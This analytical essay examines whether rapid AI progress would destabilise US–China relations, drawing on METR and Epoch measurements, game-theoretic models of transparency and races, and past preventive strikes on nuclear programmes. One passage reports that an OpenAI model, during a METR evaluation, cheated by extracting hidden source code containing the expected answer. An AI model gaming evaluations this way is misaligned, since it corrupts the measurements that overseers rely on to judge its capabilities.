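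Mazarr assumes that gains in AI turn into power gradually and that leaders can see this. He acknowledges that a single profound threshold could change the situation, as could a mistaken belief among leaders that one was near. He still expects the unevenness of actual progress to be clear enough to calm leaders, which seems optimistic given the misjudgements that led to earlier wars.

The argument from unevenness also has a gap. If AI becomes superhuman at AI research before it masters biology or strategy, it may not stay weak in those fields for long. Slow, uneven growth would then turn into fast growth, and the most important field would have no obvious military use.

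Kreps and Mazarr disagree about whether ambiguity causes attacks or prevents them, and each is probably right about a different kind of attack. A government considering a preventive attack wants to know when its rival will gain a decisive advantage. If it can't tell, it can usually wait another month, as Mazarr expects. A government considering a preemptive attack wants to know whether its rival is about to strike. If it can't tell, a false alarm becomes more likely to start a war, as Kreps fears. A long, ambiguous approach to a decisive advantage could therefore reduce the motive for preventive attack while leaving many occasions for preemptive attack.

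Kreps and Brundage disagree less than they seem to, since neither would object to progress that was slow and visible. They disagree about progress that is fast and visible. Kreps thinks good information would steady governments, while Brundage thinks governments could not absorb it in time. Brundage's dispute with Mazarr is mostly factual, and measurements of current progress can help resolve part of it.

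### How fast are AI systems improving?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "time horizon" as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a four-month lead means a time horizon about 2.2 times as long.

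The measurement has become harder to trust as the models have improved. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how evaluators treated cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The tasks also have answers a computer can check, and Faisal reports that models still do worse than people at work that requires judgement.

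*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, has a similar limitation. It combines four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one. It finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check and therefore easy to train on. Epoch cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

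Results from inside AI companies are less impressive than the benchmarks. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The working-week figure is at least ten times longer than the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed about half the time. Even so, the agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle had at least doubled in seven months.

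In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the company figures to argue that influential forecasts are far too aggressive. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, who can be much slower than a specialist working in familiar code. Naam thinks the rest reflects how messy real work is, and he finds that the gap is growing.

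OpenAI's results also vary widely by task, as Mazarr would predict. Working on their own, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The last figure is evidence against Brundage's 2025 prediction that AI would probably be superhuman at almost all coding by the end of that year. His broader forecast is that computers will do nearly every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

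### Is AI speeding up its own development?

For the most detailed outside investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

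METR's estimate may not mean that the pace of AI progress has doubled in general. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

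In informal polls reported by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so if the employees were right, something other than their productivity must have been holding progress back.

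An intelligence explosion requires AI's contribution to research to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research *f* times as fast, and each new doubling takes *g* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *g*/*f* times as long as the one before. If *f* is 1.5 and *g* is 1.3, the doubling time shrinks from four months to two weeks over 15 doublings, which take a little over two years in total. If *f* is only 1.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI keeps making researchers more productive. Nobody has measured these quantities precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

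In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates when AI will automate AI research from what happens afterwards. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. A twofold speed-up without a computing shortage rules out the view that such shortages slow progress immediately. They could still slow it later, when AI systems have more ideas than the available chips can test. METR saw no sign of serious obstacles over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

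So far, people remain essential to AI development. OpenAI still describes its researchers as a core part of the process. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He says METR also thinks the pace of development could by default accelerate further.

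### How far apart are the rivals?

The leading American developers are close together, at least in the models they sell. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. The two scores covered slightly different sets of tasks. A lead this small is more likely to encourage a competitor than to make it give up.

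The gap between the United States and China matters more for war, and neither company's score helps to measure it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how far behind a state can fall if it has the chips to run them. If the best open model were eight months behind the frontier, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give the leader an advantage of about a factor of 5. The same eight-month gap would give a far larger advantage if progress sped up. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and expect open models, though less powerful, to bring China long-term advantages.

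Public comparisons also omit the most capable systems. By October 2026 Anthropic had trained three successive models that it had not released but was using in its own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration shows up only if these internal models are counted. This is a problem for Kreps's argument, since a rival that followed public releases would have missed the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly because it could help other developers go faster, so competition is making progress less transparent as well as faster.

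Mazarr's claim that there will be no obvious moment to attack is holding up better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If outside experts with access to internal data can't be sure whether a company has passed its own threshold, a foreign government would struggle to decide when to launch an air strike.

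At the end of 2026, AI progress most resembles fast continuous growth with rivals close together, though it is much less even than that profile assumes. Both sides therefore have a strong incentive to build up but a fairly weak one to attack, because laggards can still hope to catch up and new capabilities take time to become weapons. A self-sustaining loop would make a lead of a few months much harder to close, so laggards would have less hope of catching up and more reason to attack. Turning new capabilities into weapons might still take almost as long if the weapons need factories, but not if they are software.

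## Does it help if rivals can see each other's progress?

A government can photograph a rival's data centres from orbit and estimate how much computing power they contain. It has much more trouble finding out how capable the rival's newest model is, or what the rival plans to do with it. Crisis stability and arms race stability both depend on which of these things a state can learn, how early it learns them, and whether its rival can learn as much about it.

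### What outsiders can and can't observe

| Indicator | Can outsiders observe it? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power use | Mostly, from satellites, building permits and electricity use | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | Partly, from company accounts and trade records | Smuggled chips and hidden buyers |
| Released models | Yes, by testing them | How far ahead the developer's private models are |
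| Unreleased models | Only through disclosure, leaks or spying | What they can do, and who is using them |
| Algorithms | Only through publication, leaks or spying | How much capability each chip yields |
| Automation of AI research | Barely, even with inside access | Whether progress is about to speed up |
| Intentions | Only indirectly, from words and conduct | What later leaders will want |

Sarah Kreps wants rivals to be able to follow one another's progress. In her volume with colleagues, she accepts that developers keep much of that progress in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, but she thinks energy use and hardware audits could still reveal some activity without intrusive inspections.

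A state's hardware is better evidence of what it could do than of what it has done. Suppose a state has half as many chips as its rival, but its training methods need only a quarter as much computing. It then has twice its rival's effective capacity, and satellites would not reveal this advantage.

In 2026, the acceleration in Anthropic's progress showed up only in models it had not released, and even METR, which had access to internal data, could estimate it only roughly. A foreign intelligence service would probably do worse, unless it stole that data. In 2025 Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Kreps, assumed that commercial incentives would keep breakthroughs public. That now looks too optimistic, because developers choose when to release their models and can delay longest when they have the most to hide.

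### When does seeing more prevent an attack?

In the earlier test, an attack is worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *L* exceeds *C*. Suppose the loss *L* is 100, the chance *s* that an attack works is 0.5 and the cost *C* is 20. A government thinks its rival is either close to a decisive advantage (*p* is 0.8) or far from one (*p* is 0.1), but can't tell which.

| Government's estimate that the rival is close | If it can't find out | If it can find out |
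|---|---|---|
| 30% | Benefit 15.5: it doesn't attack | It attacks if the rival is close, a 30% chance |
| 60% | Benefit 26: it attacks | It attacks if the rival is close, a 60% chance |

Better information makes the calm government more likely to attack and the frightened one less likely. If attacking carries a penalty of 60, as it might against a nuclear power, neither government attacks, whatever it learns. Visibility therefore matters most for attacks that seem to carry a small penalty, such as sabotage.

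Information can also show a government where to attack. Suppose the calm government learns nothing about how advanced its rival is, but does learn which buildings and power lines the programme depends on, and *s* rises to 0.7. The expected benefit of attacking rises from 15.5 to 21.7, so the government attacks. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller likewise argues that transparency may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack.

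The effect of seeing a rival's progress also depends on timing. A government that learns late of a rival's breakthrough can't do much about the programme itself. If it learns early, it can sabotage the programme, but it can also speed up its own research, disperse its forces or negotiate. Probably the most dangerous thing for it to learn is that the rival will win unless stopped by force, and that force would still work. A steady flow of information from the beginning is safer than one early shock, because the two sides can adjust to many small changes.

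In a crisis, poor visibility creates a different problem, because a false alarm can lead a state to attack an innocent rival. Suppose a state puts the chance of an imminent attack at 20%, and its sensors detect 90% of real preparations but also raise the alarm in 10% of innocent cases. After an alarm, it should raise its estimate to about 69%, which exceeds the 57% above which striking first is the better choice in the original strike game. The overall chance that it attacks an innocent rival is 8%. If better sensors cut the false-alarm rate to 2%, that chance falls to 1.6%. This is why Schelling thought a state could gain from paying for its enemy's warning system.

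### Open Skies and the missile gap

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of every military installation and let each other's aircraft photograph the sites. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as an "espionage plot", according to History.com's *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*.

The two countries would have had equal rights, but the United States would have gained more. *Open Skies*, a scholarly account of the proposal and its revival, describes reducing Soviet secrecy as one of its aims. The United States was much less secretive, so it had less to reveal. A complete map of military sites could also be used to choose targets, and in 1955 the United States had far more bombers able to attack them. The Soviet fear that inspection would aid targeting was therefore reasonable, even if Eisenhower's purpose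 was reassurance. Even so, Eisenhower (1956) noted in a letter to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that both governments accepted the importance of "mutual safeguards against surprise attack".

The United States began flying U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory without permission in 1956. After Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, Eisenhower defended the flights as protection against surprise attack by a country that boasted of its missiles.

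Soviet boasts about missiles were mostly empty, but few Americans could tell. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". That August an American Corona satellite returned its first film. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers, but by September it had fallen to 10 to 25, which meant the United States was ahead.

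By the time the US lowered its estimate of Soviet missile numbers, the earlier overestimate had already done much of its damage to arms race stability. Kennedy had accelerated the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in the spring of 1961, and he did not reverse that decision.

The correction also reassured Washington but gave Moscow more reason to fear an attack. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, announced American superiority in a speech, and Soviet leaders learned that their rival knew how weak they were. If Acton is right that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba a year later partly because he feared a first strike, then one-sided visibility contributed to the missile crisis. A weak state that successfully bluffs about its strength provokes a build-up, and when the bluff fails it has reason to fear for its forces.

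Satellites became more stabilising once both superpowers had them and each expected the other to be watching. No president revived the Open Skies proposal until 1989, when George H.W. Bush offered it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, according to FAS's *Open Skies*. The treaty followed in 1992, after most of the fear had gone.

### A race in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which knowing more about rivals makes disaster more likely. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

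A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The term *e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level, which can't exceed 1, depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
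- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The no-information formula comes from weighing two effects of a small cut in safety. If a team lowers its safety by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* equals *µ*/(*en*).

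For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Public information is dangerous because the leader can see exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. With full enmity, a leader's risk of disaster is 20% if it is ahead by 0.8 and 90% if it is ahead by 0.1. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so a disaster usually requires every team to be weak. At lower enmity, and when corner-cutting matters a lot, the order can reverse, as in the last row. Adding rivals usually raises the risk. With five teams and the first row's other values, it is at least 60% in all three conditions.

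Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 know a good deal about their own models, so that case is no longer possible and the practical choice is between the second and third columns. Under the model, secrecy about who is ahead is the better choice for two governments that each dread the other's victory.

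This result is narrow, though, because the teams can't attack one another, invest in more capability or make agreements, and they learn about each other's abilities but never see how careful a rival is being. Seeing a rival's caution could have the opposite effect. In the stag hunt described earlier, with a 20% risk of losing control, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will too. Evidence that the rival had stopped would raise the state's estimate above that threshold, whereas evidence that the rival was two weeks behind might lead the state to speed up.

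Acting on the result also carries a risk. *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that teams who believe ignorance is safer may adopt a culture of secrecy that keeps them from trusting one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the same problem.

### Enough transparency to verify, but not too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. A state may therefore refuse inspections, and fear of cheating can then prevent an agreement that would save both sides the cost of a build-up.

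In their model, state A monitors state B, which might build weapons secretly. Let *λ* be the chance that one round of building succeeds, *k* its cost, and *G* what B gains from success compared with being caught. Let *τ* be the chance that A detects a round that hasn't succeeded yet, and *S* the most A can offer B for complying. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B complies if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

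Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60, *k* is 2 and *λ* is 0.2. A must then detect at least 38% of B's attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, beyond which A would learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. If that maximum is 60%, any inspection regime that detects between 38% and 60% of attempts will work.

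Now suppose B can build faster, and *λ* rises to 0.3. The minimum jumps to 71%, and the maximum falls because B has more to gain from expelling the inspectors and building quickly. No level of inspection satisfies both sides, even though the inspectors are as good as before. Fast AI progress could therefore make an agreement impossible just when governments most want one. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum and a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat.

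Their historical cases fit this well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard where any spy could see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspections, and Britain refused to allow them, partly because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks were. In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos without entering the other country.

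Iraq is the most troubling case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. Saddam also had reason to keep them out, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide. A state that turned inspectors away from its AI laboratories to protect its military networks might look just as guilty.

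Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending this trade-off caused. Governments in these cases did discuss the trade-off explicitly. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere" and then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 deal gave inspectors continuous access to only one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

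AI companies already face a commercial version of the problem, which is partly why Anthropic redacted METR's evidence.

### Is AI in a "dead zone" for arms control?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They sorted 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets.

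| | Narrow use | Use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range ballistic missiles | Restricted inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Intrusive but tolerable inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, space weapons, most drones |

A state that opens its reactors to inspectors reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. This makes nuclear power an easier case than it looks, even though the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they also saw that inspections would convince the Soviet Union that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, and so make an attack less likely.

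Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. The evidence of a military purpose may lie deep in the code, and the same code may run weapons, banks and factories. In their 2025 chapter they therefore reject proposals for an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. They think companies and governments could still make military uses easier to recognise, for example by running them on separate hardware. (Their proposal for an AI cartel rests on this idea.)

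Their argument is convincing for a ban on military AI, but less so for a limit on all very large training runs, because inspectors enforcing such a limit wouldn't need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material fairly easily, because the plants are large, few and slow. They would have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning existing material into weapons. Big data centres resemble the plants, at least while frontier training needs so many chips. However, a limit on large training runs would also restrict civilian AI, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it without any visible violation.

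Vaynman and Volpe suggest in *Dual Use Deception* that states might regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, though they would then detect a violation only after the damage was done. Late detection may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it is a poor safeguard against a rival that gains a decisive advantage, because the victim might be unable to respond.

### Can uncertainty itself keep the peace?

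Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, sees more benefit in uncertainty about AI. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that this uncertainty is built into the technology and will last. Nobody knows which methods will work next, how they will perform in battle or how quickly an enemy will find countermeasures. States also don't know what their rivals know. A government may wrongly believe that its own programme is secret, since intrusions can go unnoticed for years. The United States discovered only in 2023 that the Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside its critical infrastructure for that long.

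Drexler concludes that no state can justifiably be confident of winning, so cooperation is safer. He thinks the most dangerous moment may come when that uncertainty clears. A state that becomes sure it is losing might treat defeat as a threat to its existence and turn to nuclear options, including a high-altitude explosion meant to destroy data centres without directly killing anyone.

The Armstrong model gives his view some support, as does Roussel and colleagues' finding that doubling the uncertainty about who will win makes it much easier to justify pausing alone. The earlier arithmetic also supports his view, but only for governments that start out calm. A frightened government that can't see its rival's progress may attack or build for the worst case, as the missile gap showed.

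Drexler's argument also depends on leaders recognising how little they know. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain, without good reason, that they would defeat Japan, and they fought. Uncertainty restrains a government that doubts its own estimates, but it helps cause war when each side is confident of winning.

He recommends "structured transparency", in which states verify chosen facts about weapons and limits while concealing the details. Whether this helps depends on which facts they choose.

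### Which information helps?

| What the rival learns | Crisis stability | Arms race stability |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliatory forces would survive, but not where they are | Helps | Helps |
| A pause or limit is being kept | Helps | Helps |
| Who or what caused an attack or a failure | Helps | Little effect |
| National totals of chips and computing power | Little effect | Helps if the truth is below the fear |
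| Exact sites, power supplies and backups | Harms | Helps if needed to verify a limit |
| Exactly who is ahead, and by how much | Harms if a laggard sees its last chance to act | Harms in a close race |

A state gains most by showing that its nuclear forces can survive a first strike. Its rival then has less reason to attempt one, and the state itself has less reason to fear losing the AI race. It can show that it has submarines at sea without publishing their routes. Proof that a rival is keeping to a pause in AI training also removes a reason to race and a reason to attack. But the monitoring has to be continuous, because if it suddenly stopped, the other side might assume that training had restarted.

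Evidence about the cause of a failure matters mainly in a crisis. If a data centre goes down during a confrontation over Taiwan, the owner needs to know whether the cause was a cooling fault, a criminal or the Chinese army. Mueller writes that the ability to trace covert attacks appears "unequivocally desirable". That ability would do little to slow an arms build-up, since a state can be sure that nobody has attacked it and still fear falling behind.

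Disclosing national totals mostly affects the build-up, as does exchanging plans, which the superpowers promised to do in 1990. A total can calm a rival that has overestimated it but alarm one that has underestimated it. It is less useful to an attacker than a list of sites, but a rival has little reason to believe a total it can't check, and checking it may require the list.

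## What do past weapons programmes and war games show?

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to slow it down, but governments have been attacking nuclear programmes since 1942. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The attacks he describes targeted only the programmes of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons. Only Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were surprise attacks on countries it was not already fighting.

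Governments also considered attacking the programmes of China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, but did not. All six produced nuclear weapons, while none of the four attacked programmes is known to have done so. Bombing doesn't fully explain this difference. Germany and Iraq also lost wars, and attackers prefer programmes that are easy to cripple, such as those of Iraq and Syria, which each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked.

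| Programme | Attack made or considered | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway | No | Bombing in 1943 delayed production by a few months |
| China, early 1960s | The United States considered strikes and sabotage | No | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered a strike | Yes, with a small arsenal | No strike |
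| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor | No | Effect on the wider programme disputed |
| Israel, 1991 | Iraq fired Scud missiles at the Dimona plant | Yes | The missiles missed |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered strikes | No | A temporary deal, then a test in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor before it was running | No | Syria bulldozed the remains |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants | No | A delay of some months |

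### Does fear of retaliation stop attackers?

In the main statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged.

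Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. They did not test the estimate under other assumptions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict appears to matter, but how much is uncertain.

In a discussion-paper version, Fuhrmann and Kreps report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they thought the other side's bomb would be dangerous enough. This suggests that fear of retaliation might not stop a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI, since it would see a very large danger. But the retaliation in their data could only be conventional. They also count a plan as serious consideration of an attack even if leaders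 dropped it because they feared retaliation. Fuhrmann himself attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the expected military consequences.

All the non-nuclear states that suffered attacks were non-democratic. Fuhrmann attributes this to autocrats facing fewer constraints at home, which makes their weapons more frightening to others. However, apart from Iran and Iraq, which bombed each other, the attackers he describes were the United States, Britain and Israel, so the pattern may only reflect who their enemies were. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that American data centres would be safe from China.

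### The decision not to attack China

The American debate of the early 1960s over China's nuclear programme is probably the best guide to how a superpower decides whether to stop a large rival. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his options included using Taiwanese saboteurs and launching tactical nuclear strikes on China's facilities. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found in declassified documents that his administration also sounded out the Soviet Union in 1963 about joint action, without success.

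A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, then argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power much less than Kennedy feared. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a weapon than attack it without provocation, and China tested one a month later. Officials had lowered their estimate of the loss from a Chinese bomb (*L* in the earlier test for attacking) but still thought an attack would have serious drawbacks. China has now had nuclear weapons for over sixty years without using one, though that doesn't prove Kennedy's fear was unreasonable at the time.

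The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969, when China already had a small arsenal. Moscow held back, but Lin Biao, fearing such an attack, raised China's alert level that October. Fear of a preventive attack can make a preemptive one more likely, even if the preventive attack never happens.

### How much delay did the attacks gain?

Iranian jets bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980 and did only minor damage. Israel destroyed it the following June, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and international inspectors were monitoring it, so it would have been a difficult place to make a bomb in secret. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the Israeli raid prompted Iraq to begin a covert weapons programme it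 had not had before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, some nuclear facilities escaped partly because American planners didn't know about them.

The figures for Iran are better. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign. Before the campaign, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year. By these estimates, the campaign delayed a possible bomb by three to nine months.

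The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Two months later, with the fighting stalled since a truce on 7 April, the estimate had not changed. American forces had mostly hit conventional targets, and few nuclear sites remained that bombs could readily and safely destroy. The estimates come from anonymous officials, and the true delay could be longer. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. The estimates also assume that Iran decides to build one. American intelligence agencies believe it stopped work on a warhead in 2003, so delaying its capability doesn't necessarily delay an actual bomb.

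Bombing Iran's enrichment plants did not remove the uranium they had already enriched. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs after further enrichment, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't say where it is. An attacker might have the same problem with AI, because a finished model, like enriched uranium, contains the results of years of work in a form that is easy to move. Unlike uranium, a model can also be copied, but it can't run without chips.

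The attack also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only site inspectors visited in the autumn quarter of 2026 was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. A government that bombs a rival's AI programme might likewise gain a few months but lose its best information about what the rival does next.

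Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it could still retaliate. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's oil supplies, and its drones hit Kuwait's main airport, killing one person and wounding dozens. On 4 December 2026, the strait was still closed, the United States was blockading Iranian ports and President Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Force also had not made Iran more willing to compromise. In July, American analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

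This supports Karl Mueller's view that a state deters attacks on its AI programme mainly by threatening harm elsewhere. However, Iran's ability to close the strait was well known before the war and did not prevent it.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Most of the attacks above were attempts to stop a build-up. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether build-ups themselves make war more likely.

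In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82%) ended in war. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, only 3 (4%) ended in war. If these figures showed that arms races make disputes much more likely to end in war, an AI arms race would be extremely dangerous even if neither side ever considered a preventive attack.

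Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of opponents in the two world wars as a separate case, so a few wars supplied most of his cases. In a 1983 study, Paul Diehl combined the linked disputes and counted an arms race only if both sides were arming quickly. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

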